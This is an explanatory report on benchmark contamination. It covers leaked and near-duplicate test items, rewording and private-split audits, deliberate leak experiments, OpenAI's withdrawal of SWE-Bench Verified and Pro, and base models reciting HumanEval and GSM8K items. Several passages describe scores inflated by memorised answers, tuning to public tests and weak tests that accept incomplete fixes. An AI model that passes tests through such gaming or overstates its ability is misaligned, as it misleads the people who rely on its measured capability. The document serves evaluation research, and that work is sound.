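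SWE-rebench applies the method to software. An automated system gathers recent programming tasks from the code-sharing site GitHub, and the leaderboard marks results where a model might have been trained on the tasks. Each new batch may involve different projects and kinds of bug, so a change in a model's score over several months can come from differences between the tasks.

Testing a model on questions published after its training cutoff does not fully rule out earlier exposure to similar or identical material. A new contest problem may closely resemble an old one, and developers may add material in later stages of training that is newer than the cutoff they announce for the main stage.

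### Problems that nobody has solved

Open research problems offer stronger protection because no solution exists to leak. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the ones he considered important and difficult. Models must write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

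GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%, and the other four models tested solved none. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a $300 budget per attempt. In further attempts outside the benchmark's rules, many with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra solved three more. Luck played a large part in some of these solutions. For instance, the model solved problem 548 in one of three attempts.

The difference between 97.6% on Tier 4 and 3% on the Erdős problems does not measure inflation, because the Erdős problems are far harder. The gains on the two sets are not comparable either. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 83.0% on Tier 4 and zero on the Erdős problems. It could have improved considerably and still solved none of the Erdős problems.

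Solutions will also spread once models or people find them. Epoch AI proposes to remove any problem solved before a model's training data ends and to compare all models on the problems that remain. Using the same problems for every model is essential because the easiest ones will probably be solved first. The remaining set will then be harder, and a new model's percentage on it would look worse than an older model's percentage on the full list. The set will also shrink, which makes small differences between models harder to detect.

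### DeepSWE and the life of a new test

Existing software benchmarks are especially exposed to contamination. SWE-Bench Verified takes real bug reports from 12 popular projects, whose later code includes the fixes. DeepSWE, a 2026 benchmark from the company Datacurve, was designed to avoid this. It has 113 tasks in 91 open-source projects and five programming languages. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never merged the solutions into the projects, which Epoch AI credits with limiting contamination. A model could still have learned a project's code well in training, but that code would not include the solutions.

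Every model uses the same harness, without internet access, and attempts the full set of tests four times. A handwritten program checks whether the finished software behaves correctly, so a model doesn't have to reproduce one particular solution. If a model runs out of time or exceeds its limit on text, the attempt counts as a failure.

DeepSWE was a good candidate for an audit test at first because nobody could have prepared for its tasks. It will be hard for it to remain one, because its public leaderboard and Epoch AI's charts of its results give developers a reason to prepare. They can do so without the solutions by training models on similar long programming tasks. Altered versions of the tasks could help show whether models rely on details of the published ones, but such training might raise scores on the altered versions too.

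FrontierMath has already gone through this change. When it appeared in November 2024, leading models solved less than 2% of its problems, and when Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the top score on it was about 5%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch announcement advertises 98% on Tier 4 and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles that require models to work out unfamiliar rules. The rise on Tier 4 is probably mostly real, given the held-out problems, but a test that features in launch announcements can no longer serve as a low-stakes audit of other benchmarks.

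The date of a score therefore matters as much as the name of the test. A model released before DeepSWE existed took the test unprepared, but one released a year later may have been prepared for it. If it was, comparing the two scores would count the effects of preparation as progress, even though the test was meant to expose those effects.

### Government tests with secret questions

A government evaluator has less reason than a company to advertise its own benchmark, and can keep the questions secret for longer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests American and Chinese models on public and private benchmarks. According to NIST, CAISI evaluated three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 public and private benchmarks, including some it had built with universities and other agencies.

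For software, CAISI built a private test called PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a command-line tool in a different programming language. Hidden tests then check whether the new version works. The table combines results from CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published two months later.

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (non-public) | Level gap |
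|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 80.1% | 9.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% | 26.4 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% | 3.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% | 19 points |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% | 33.6 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 43.8% | 29.8 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% | 32 points |

The two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, have gaps of about 34 and 30 points, which could mean that their developers tuned them to the public benchmark. GLM-5.2's developer placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly less capable than Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

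But GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, has nearly the same scores as DeepSeek V4 Pro on both tests. If it is a fair reference model, a gap of about 30 points is normal for models at this level, and the two Chinese models' gaps are not evidence of unusual inflation. Weak and strong models' scores differ much more on PortBench than on SWE-Bench Verified. These results cannot rule out inflation in GPT-5.4 mini's own public score.

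The gains vary too much between model pairs to measure inflation. From GPT-5.4 mini to GPT-5.5, the public score rises by 8 points and the PortBench score by 37. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the public score also rises by 8 points, but the PortBench score rises by only about 1. The formula for the inflated share would give a large negative number for the OpenAI models and around 90% for Anthropic's. The PortBench scores have standard errors of several points, so the Opus models' true gain on PortBench could easily be 8 points as well. Translating whole programs and fixing bugs are also different skills, and a new model may improve more at one than the other.

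CAISI's results give a reason to distrust a developer's choice of tests. DeepSeek's own report suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, it was closer to GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look worse. If DeepSeek included only the tests on which its model did well, its report could overstate the model's ability even if every score was accurate.

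Keeping questions private explains only part of that disagreement. V4 Pro finished ahead of Opus 4.6 or within 5 points of it on six of CAISI's seven public tests, but trailed by 16 and 17 points on the two non-public ones. This suggests inflation on the public tests, although V4 Pro also trailed by 14 points on the seventh public test, which involves hacking challenges, and three of the six close results came from mathematics tests where both models scored above 90% and had little room to differ.

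The other non-public test was part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. The foundation calls this part "semi-private" because a few outside organisations may have seen the puzzles while running tests. GPT-5.5 scored 79%, Opus 4.6 scored 63% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46%. The models are unlikely to have seen these puzzles, but the scores are of little use for estimating inflation without the same models' scores on the public puzzles. Scores from the official leaderboard would not be comparable, because CAISI averages results across tasks differently. A fair comparison would need one evaluator to run both sets of puzzles with the same harness and scoring rule.

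## Reworded tasks and experiments with deliberate leaks

Auditors who have no private questions can alter the published ones and check whether scores fall. A model that solves a task only because it has seen it before should do worse after a small change. In 2024, researchers at Apple built GSM-Symbolic by turning GSM8K problems into templates with interchangeable names and numbers. Models generally scored lower on the new versions, especially when the numbers changed. But new numbers can make the arithmetic harder, so familiarity with the original problems may not explain the whole drop.

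### Altered programming tasks

Gavin Lo and Justin Lo applied the idea to software in MaxxBench, which they introduced in October 2026. They changed the requirements or the starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, the benchmark that Datacurve wrote from scratch, and updated the reference solutions and tests to match. One change requires lowercase filenames. Many AI agents scored much lower on the altered tasks.

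*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a rerun with two models in one harness, with four attempts at each original task and two at each altered one:

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Level gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |
| Kimi's lead | 8.0 points | 5.5 points | |

The researchers suggest that leading models may have overfit to particular benchmarks. But the altered tasks may also be harder, because a changed requirement gives a model one more thing to get wrong. The researchers report no check of this in the main text. DeepSeek's model lost 18% of its original score and Kimi lost 19%. The same losses would appear if neither model had seen DeepSWE and each mishandled the change in nearly one in five attempts that would otherwise have succeeded.

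The drop can also exaggerate inflation because a model that remembers the original solution may reuse it on the altered task, where it no longer works. A model might fail the altered task this way even if it could have solved both versions from scratch. That would be a real weakness, but it would not mean that the original score was too high.

Kimi's lead over DeepSeek shrinks by 2.5 points, or 31%, on the altered tasks. But 2.5 points is only about two of the 89 tasks, so these results cannot show that Kimi depends more on familiarity than DeepSeek does.

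Auditors could use models trained before DeepSWE's release as a reference, since any drop in their scores must come from the alterations or chance. If their scores also fell by about 18%, added difficulty would be enough to explain the results. Auditors could also write new tasks, keep them private and alter them in the same way. No model would be familiar with the unaltered versions, so the drop on these tasks would measure the added difficulty directly.

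### Paired wordings and a control bank

In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) built a control of this kind into an audit that changes only the wording of questions. They drew 200 questions at random from GSM8K and 200 from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles. A language model from outside the families they planned to audit wrote two new wordings of each question.

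The GSM8K rewrites have new names and sentence structures but the same numbers, logic and answers. The ARC rewrites change only the question and keep the four options word for word. A program checked that the rewrites followed these rules. The researchers also read some of the rewrites, but only after they had the results. They found one ungrammatical question and no changed answers.

For each question, the audit calculates

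public-wording advantage = original − (rewrite 1 + rewrite 2) / 2

where each term is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not. A model that gets the original and one of the rewrites right has an advantage of 0.5 on that question. The average over all the questions is a level gap, and it has two parts:

measured advantage = effect of exposure + effect of rewording

Rewording can affect a model's score even on questions it has never seen, because a rewrite may be slightly harder or less natural than the original. To estimate this effect, Opoku and Banahene prepared a control bank of 60 new word problems and 40 new science questions, each with two rewrites. They kept the bank private until the test was over, so any gap between its original and reworded scores must come from rewording or chance.

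Rewording may not have exactly the same effect on the control bank as on the benchmark. For one thing, people wrote GSM8K's problems, while a language model drafted the control questions. The audit therefore allows the two effects to differ by up to a chosen amount, ρ. The main results use 2 percentage points, and the researchers repeated the calculation with values from 0 to 10. This gives a sensitivity interval for the effect of exposure:

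lower limit = lowest plausible advantage − highest plausible control gap − ρ

upper limit = highest plausible advantage − lowest plausible control gap + ρ

On GSM8K, for example, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini had an advantage of 1.8 points (± about 4.0) and a control gap of 0.8 points (± about 5.6). The lower limit is −2.2 − 6.4 − 2 = −10.6 points, and the upper limit is 5.8 + 4.8 + 2 = 12.6 points. The interval is wide because it adds the uncertainty in both measurements to the 2-point allowance for a mismatch.

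Before the test, Opoku and Banahene decided to report evidence of exposure only if both the ordinary interval for the measured advantage and the sensitivity interval excluded zero.

### The results for five open models

No model met that standard on either benchmark. The table gives each advantage and control gap in percentage points.

| Model | GSM8K advantage | GSM8K control gap | ARC advantage | ARC control gap |
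|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | −8.8 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1.8 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −2.5 | 3.3 | −0.8 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.5 | −1.7 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

All ten ordinary intervals for the advantage included zero. The upper end was about 5 points or less in four of them and never above 21.

In the first run, a length limit cut off between 11% and 41% of each model's GSM8K answers. With a higher limit, Qwen2.5-7B's score on the public wording rose from 71% to 93%, but its advantage stayed close to zero. The other four models showed no evidence of exposure in the rerun either.

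The researchers had scored ARC by measuring which option's text each model assigned the highest probability. When they had the models write the letter of an answer instead, they still found no sign of exposure. But OLMo-2-7B and SmolLM2-1.7B now had gaps of 8.8 points on the control bank, more than chance would readily explain, even though nobody had published any version of those questions. An auditor testing a public benchmark without a control bank could easily have mistaken such a gap for contamination.

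Opoku and Banahene also tried a detector that compares a model's confidence on the original questions with its confidence on the rewrites. It flagged only Phi-3-mini on ARC. The model was more confident on the original questions but no more accurate, so even if it recognised them, that did not raise its score. With ten comparisons, one flag of this strength could also be due to chance.

The audit could have missed a fairly large effect. In simulations with a 10-point advantage added to the real data, the ordinary interval detected the advantage at least 95% of the time, but the full standard detected it in only 5% of GSM8K audits and 11% of ARC audits. The small control bank was a large part of the problem. Even with 800 benchmark questions and 200 control questions, the detection rate on GSM8K would be 58%. The researchers designed an audit with 800 GSM8K problems and 900 control problems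 but had not run it when they published their results.

### The part of a leak that rewording hides

Adding questions can fix low detection rates. A more basic problem is that a leak may raise scores on the rewrites as well as the originals. To measure this, Opoku and Banahene deliberately leaked questions to models.

The researchers gave four small models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, additional training (fine-tuning) on 1,000 examples. These included the public wording of 100 of the 200 GSM8K problems in the audit, but none of the rewrites. The other 100 problems served as a comparison. The researchers repeated the training four times per model with different random seeds.

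The comparison was necessary because fine-tuning can damage a model's general abilities. In the first run with Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on the unleaked problems fell by nine points. The researchers therefore defined the gain from a leak as

gain = change on leaked problems − change on unleaked problems

and calculated it separately for the public wording and for the rewrites, which the models had never seen:

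| Model | Gain on leaked wording | Gain on unseen rewrites | Visible to the audit | Invisible share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 points | 15.4 points | 8.9 points | 63% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 points | 4.0 points | 8.5 points | 32% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 points | 36.1 points | 9.9 points | 78% |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 points | 21.3 points | −3.3 points | 118% |
| Average | 25.2 points | 19.2 points | 6.0 points | 76% |

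A rewritten problem keeps the numbers and answer of the original, so a model that has learned the problem can often still get it right under new names. The leak then raises both scores, and subtracting one from the other removes the gain they share:

visible part = 25.2 − 19.2 = 6.0 points

invisible share = 19.2 ÷ 25.2 = 76%

The 95% interval for the invisible share runs from 50% to 113%. A share above 100% means the leak raised accuracy more on the rewrites than on the leaked wording. This happened with StableLM, where the leak raised accuracy on the public wording by 18 points, yet an audit would have shown a small gap in the wrong direction. More training runs would not narrow the interval much, because every run uses the same 200 problems.

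The average also combines different situations. OLMo-2-1B lost 34 points on the unleaked problems in its first run, so much of its apparent gain came from retaining the leaked problems while its other abilities got worse. SmolLM2 learned less from the leak, and most of what it gained was visible.

The researchers also ran the full audit on the first Qwen model they had contaminated. Averaged over all 200 problems, half of them leaked, the model's public-wording advantage rose from −2.5 to 0.8 points, and the audit found no evidence of exposure despite the leaks.

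A private split would have done better here. The unleaked problems came from the same random sample as the leaked ones, so comparing the two groups is much like comparing the public and private parts of a benchmark, and it shows the whole 25-point gain. A rebuilt test such as GSM1k should also show most of it, because its problems have different numbers and answers. A model can depend on having seen certain problems, or very similar ones, without depending on their exact words. This may be why Phi-3-mini showed no clear advantage from GSM8K's wording, although Phi models as a group had done worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K.

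### Rewording the question but keeping the options

Comparing public questions with rewrites missed even more of the inflation on ARC. Opoku and Banahene trained StableLM on 100 ARC questions, each followed by the text of the correct option. Relative to unleaked questions, accuracy rose by 49 points on the public wording and 51 points on the rewrites, so the audit gap was −2 points. The correct option appeared word for word in both versions, so a model that had memorised it did not need the original question.

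An earlier attempt had failed because the training examples ended with the letter of the correct option, such as "Answer: A", while the scoring method showed the model only the options' text. The model learned to favour the first option, and its accuracy fell by 18 points on the leaked questions and rose by four on the others. A leak evidently raises scores only if the test lets the model use what it has learned.

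The researchers had planned to stop after this attempt, whatever its result, but they continued when it failed. They disclosed that they had broken their own rule and argued that the training examples had caused the failure. A later run with the same training but no leaked questions produced differences of at most 2 points, so the fine-tuning itself did not create the large gains.

The researchers also made deeper rewrites that changed the answer options as well as the question. On these, the leak raised accuracy by about 20 points, averaged over four training runs. An audit using the deeper rewrites would have shown a gap of nearly 30 points instead of none, but it would still have missed part of the leak's effect. How much it would have missed is unclear, because the model answered every leaked question correctly in its original wording, so the gain there could not have been larger. No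 person had read the deeper rewrites in full to check that each still had only one correct option.

Other researchers have found larger visible effects. As Opoku and Banahene describe it, a 2026 study by Xiao and Cheng reanalysed results from 47 public models and from 74 versions of Llama 2 7B with known amounts of contamination. The results had been published by the team behind ConStat, a method for detecting contamination using reference models. Xiao and Cheng subtracted each model's accuracy on paraphrases from its accuracy on the originals, then compared the difference with that of a clean base model.

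The gap was 18.7 points after training on the test questions and −1.2 points after training only on the benchmark's legitimate practice questions. Rewording can therefore reveal a leak, at least when the exposure is strong enough. But when the models trained on the paraphrases instead of the originals, the gap was −9.1 points, so an auditor looking for a positive gap would have missed the contamination.

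Xiao and Cheng's results also show why a control is essential, since even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the HellaSwag paraphrases. They mainly studied whether contamination changes the order of models on a leaderboard, and concluded that it rarely does. That is reassuring for someone choosing between models, but every score can be inflated without changing the ranking.

### A leak with no skill to learn

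In the GSM8K experiment, a model might improve on a reworded problem because it remembers the original or because it has learned how to solve that kind of problem. The comparison with unleaked problems controls for general improvement, but a model could still learn a method that works only on certain problems. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) used tasks that no amount of skill could solve.

Each task is a small program with one missing value. A program might have to keep every record above a threshold, which could be 3, 5, 7 or 9. A private list, which the model cannot see during the test, links a code in the task to the correct value. A model that has never seen the list can only guess, so it will be right about 25% of the time. Singh ran all four versions of every program to confirm that only one gave the correct results.

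There were 2,048 of these tasks, half in the database language SQL and half in Python. For each language, Singh trained two copies of a model, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks. For every task, one copy was trained on the answer and the other was not, so a difference in difficulty between leaked and unleaked tasks could not affect the comparison. The training data gave each answer in two formats and repeated each one 32 times.

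Singh tested the models on the original tasks, on paraphrases and on restructured versions in which the names of the data fields or tables had changed:

| Model and language | Gain on original | Gain on paraphrase | Gain on restructured version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 3.2 points | 3.2 points | 3.3 points |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 7.2 points | 7.5 points | 2.8 points |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 10.7 points | 10.3 points | 5.6 points |
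| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 4.3 points | 4.1 points | 4.5 points |
| Average | 6.3 points | 6.3 points | 4.1 points |

An audit based on the paraphrases would have detected almost none of the effect, and even one based on the restructured versions would have missed about 64% of it on average. Because there was no skill to learn, all the gain on the paraphrases must have come from remembering the answers.

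However, the tasks made this kind of memory unusually easy to transfer. Every version of a task kept the same identifying code, so a model could recall the answer from that code alone. Ordinary benchmark questions have no such code, although distinctive numbers or names may serve the same purpose.

After 64 repetitions of each answer, accuracy had risen only from 25% to between 28% and 36%, whereas StableLM had learned all 100 leaked ARC questions. The effect of a leak depends on the material and the training as well as the number of repetitions, so the number of leaked questions is a poor measure of how much a score has risen.

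### Near-duplicates in training data

Private splits exposed inflation that rewording missed because training on the leaked problems helped less, or not at all, with the private ones. That gap does not always appear. *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) studies "soft contamination", in which the training data contains near-duplicates of test questions, with essentially the same content but different wording.

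The researchers searched the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish. The search covered all the fine-tuning data and 1% of the much larger body of text from earlier training. A language model helped them judge whether the closest matches were equivalent to the benchmark problems, and they checked a sample by hand. They found near-duplicates of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and of 76% of the problems they examined from the contest site Codeforces. One of Olmo's training sets also contained exact copies of 70% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles.

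Near-duplicates don't always come from a leak. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, which many programmers have written independently. Opoku and Banahene cite a 2023 experiment by Shuo Yang and colleagues in which reworded test questions got past filters that search for matching strings of words. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on the reworded questions matched far larger models.

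To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues used MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as stories, because they had found nothing like it in Olmo's training data. They fine-tuned models on 10,000 examples, 500 of which were near-duplicates of MuSR problems. There were four for each of 125 problems, while another 125 problems had none. For comparison, they trained the same models on 10,000 clean examples. The near-duplicates raised scores on both halves of the test:

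| Model | Gain on problems with near-duplicates | Gain on the other problems | Ratio of the two gains |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points | 67% |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points | 75% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points | 75% |

If the second half of MuSR had been a private split, comparing public and private scores would have missed between two-thirds and three-quarters of the gain from training. Training raised the Olmo model's public score by almost 17 points, but the gap between its public and private scores would have been only 5.5 points.

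A different benchmark would have revealed more. Olmo's score on TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles, did not rise, which suggests that the model got better at MuSR problems rather than at reasoning in general. Similarly, the advantage in the 1991 school study carried over to a parallel form but not to a different test. Qwen3 improved modestly on TrueDetective, so some of its gain may have been more general.

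The pattern varied with the benchmark. In a separate experiment with more concentrated training, exact copies of half of MBPP raised Olmo's accuracy on that half from 46% to 63%, but accuracy on the other half rose only to 49%. Comparison with a private split would have revealed most of that inflation. Near-duplicates raised accuracy on the two halves to 55% and 54%, so the same comparison would have revealed almost none of their effect. On ZebraLogic, near-duplicates barely helped, and one kind lowered the score.

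Some of these gains probably reflected a real improvement in programming. After training on the MBPP near-duplicates, Olmo's score on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, rose from 55% to 67%, a larger increase than on MBPP itself. The training examples also included reasoning written by a stronger model, which could have taught Olmo a better method.

Spiesberger and colleagues chose a realistic number of near-duplicates based on their estimate that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples resemble a given MBPP problem. Unlike MuSR's stories, short Python exercises are common online, so this rate may be realistic for simple programming but far too high for more unusual tasks.

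### From small models to leading ones

Most of the models in these experiments had between 1 and 9 billion parameters, and the largest had 31 billion. The researchers also added the leaked material late in training and in concentrated form. Leading models are much larger, and leaked questions may make up a tiny part of their training data and appear long before training ends.

Later training can reduce the effect of a leak. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned two models on reasoning problems, with and without half the questions from six mathematics and science benchmarks. Including the benchmark questions raised the average score by 8.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. After a short period of reinforcement learning on other problems, the advantage shrank to 5.0 points for Qwen but only to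 6.3 for Llama.

The original Qwen model averaged 27%. Clean fine-tuning raised its average to 38%, while fine-tuning that included the benchmark questions raised it to 47%. Someone who saw only the first and last scores would report a gain of 20 points, 44% of which came from the leak. When the benchmark questions appeared only in the reinforcement learning stage, where the model practised on its own answers, they made no significant difference.

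A larger model could gain more or less from a leak than a smaller one. Research that Singh cites found that larger models memorise more of their training data, but the GSM1k results suggested that more capable models have less to gain from memorised answers. Singh's own results were mixed, with the larger model gaining more from the leak in SQL and less in Python.

The invisible share could be higher in leading models, since they are better at recognising the same problem in different words. It could also be lower if a few scattered copies of a problem leave only a weak memory that depends on the exact wording. None of these experiments tested a leading model, so there is no direct evidence either way.

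The 76% figure is therefore a poor basis for correcting other audits. Suppose a rewording audit finds a gap of 5 points. If the audit misses 76% of the effect, the total effect is about 21 points, but if it misses 50%, the total is 10. If the missed share is 100% or more, the calculation has no meaningful answer, because a leak would leave no positive gap.

The small models are better evidence of how an audit can fail than of how much inflation it misses. A remembered answer helps a model of any size as long as the reworded question has the same answer. If a leading model does equally well on original and reworded questions, its score probably does not depend much on their exact wording, but it may still depend on the model having seen the questions before.

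## Models that recite test content

If a model reproduces a test question or answer that wasn't in its prompt, the material was probably in its training data. This is more direct evidence of contamination than a score gap, which could have other causes, but it doesn't show how many points, if any, the contamination added. Some evidence links score gaps to possible exposure, such as the finding that models with larger gaps between GSM8K and GSM1k tended to assign higher probability to GSM8K's text.

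### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-Bench Verified

SWE-Bench Verified grades a model's bug fixes by running hidden tests on them. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because of contamination and faulty tests, and urged other developers to do the same.

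OpenAI first saw signs of contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests depended on a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter and roughly which version of Django, a web framework, introduced it.

OpenAI looked for more cases by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 received each task's description, official fix and tests, and had 15 turns to draw out details, changing its approach as it went. Another model judged how much new information each reply contained. GPT-5 could have given away the answers in its questions, so a second judge checked the strongest cases for this, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

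All three models reproduced details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 received a task's ID and a hint that Django shouldn't query its database when the username is missing. It produced the exact fix, including a check for a missing password that the hint didn't mention. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's ID and wrote out the fix with the correct line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. This last example is weaker evidence, because the comment was in Astropy's public code until the official fix deleted it, so a model could have learned it without seeing the fix.

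OpenAI published examples rather than a count, so its results don't show how much of the benchmark each model could recite. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) also criticises the company for not releasing its findings task by task.

The second problem was faulty tests. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them. The most common fault, in 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, was a test that required one particular implementation, such as a function named "get_annotation" when the description never gave that name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. The faulty tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The engineers reviewed only tasks that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark.

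Faulty tests also give contaminated models a larger advantage. If a model has to guess a function's name, it will usually fail unless it remembers the official fix. The 31 nearly impossible tasks account for about 6 percentage points of GPT-5.2's score. But even if the model solved them all from memory, those points may not overstate its skill, because the tests might have rejected good fixes that it wrote unaided.

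### What happened to SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects, and they often require changes to several files. When OpenAI had questioned models about SWE-Bench Pro, it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination, and no model had reproduced a complete fix.

The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The company then audited this benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and AI agents and engineers examined them separately. The agents' review, with a researcher making the final decisions, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), while the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation in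 July 2026, five months after making it.

This time the reason was faulty tasks, not contamination. Overly strict tests lower scores by rejecting correct solutions, while weak tests raise them by accepting incomplete ones. The engineers identified weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks. A model can benefit from weak tests without having seen the benchmark, so questioning the model would fail to detect some inflation.

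The developers also had evidence of memorisation. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI acknowledged it in a note to the SWE-Bench Pro score in its GPT-5.5 launch announcement. Anthropic disclosed that its own checks had flagged some of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro.

For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, leaving 642. They checked each rewritten instruction by requiring an engineer to solve the task from it without having seen the original version or the official fix. They also blocked internet access during tests, because agents could otherwise look up published answers.

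Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the revised tasks. The repairs removed faults that had held scores down, so the rise from 80.3% to 99.4% does not measure progress. The repairs also do not address memorisation, because the official fixes are unchanged and remain in the projects' public code.

### Base models that carry on with the test

A base model, which has not yet been trained as an assistant, continues whatever text it receives. To test one, evaluators usually show it several solved examples followed by a new question, and cut off its output after the answer. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, researchers let four public base models keep writing past that point.

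Some models wrote out other questions from the same test. After solving one exercise from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base produced the next four in order, with their official solutions. It also reproduced a misspelling in the original, "examble".

The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any answer options or accompanying passage, and the official answer. They ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but accepted no paraphrases. For a programming problem, the model had to reproduce the official code, and a different working solution did not count. They did not count the question the model was answering or the examples in its prompt.

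The table shows the share of each test that counts as leaked under this rule, for six of the 20 benchmarks. OpenBookQA and GPQA are science tests, and MATH-500 contains competition-style math problems.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
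| GPQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| MATH-500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

ERNIE's results are very strong evidence of contamination, because a model could not plausibly guess hundreds of exact questions and answers. The results do not show whether its developer, Baidu, deliberately included the tests in the training data or collected them with other web text.

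A model can sometimes reproduce a test item exactly without having seen it in training. WinoGrande, another of the 20 benchmarks, consists of paired sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers. A model given "Sarah was a much better surgeon than Maria so _ always got the easier cases" can produce the other sentence by changing "easier" to "harder". All four models reproduced 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, including the two that recited little else, and the researchers do not treat this as evidence of a leak.

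The rule can also miss exposure. HumanEval+ has the same questions as HumanEval but uses its own official solutions. ERNIE recited 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but only 6.1% counted as leaked because the accompanying code usually did not match the official solutions. The researchers also allowed up to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) of output on OpenBookQA but only 256 on MMLU, which left models less room to recite MMLU content.

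### Scores without the leaked questions

The researchers then recalculated each model's score, counting every leaked question as wrong and keeping the total number of questions the same. They call the result the Anti-Hack score. These are the averages over all 20 benchmarks:

| Model | Original score | Anti-Hack score | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 | 1.47 points |
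| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 | 1.31 points |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 | 4.98 points |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 | 16.62 points |

ERNIE drops from first place to last under the Anti-Hack score, which gives no credit for leaked questions. The model might have answered many of those questions correctly without having seen them, so the Anti-Hack score is a lower bound on its ability, and the 16.62-point drop is not an estimate of how much its score was inflated.

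On GSM8K, for example, ERNIE's score falls from 91.2% to 17.2%. The model got about 86% of the unrecited questions right (17.2 ÷ 19.9). If it would have done equally well on the recited questions without having seen them, its score would have been about 86%, and the leak would have added about 5 points, not 74.

The leak seems to have mattered more on GPQA, where the score falls from 59.2% to 32.8%. ERNIE got about 76% of the recited questions right, compared with 50% of the rest. The other three models, which recited no complete GPQA questions, scored between 48% and 51% on the whole test. If ERNIE had done no better on the recited questions than on the rest, it would have scored about the same as those models, which would put the inflation near 9 points.

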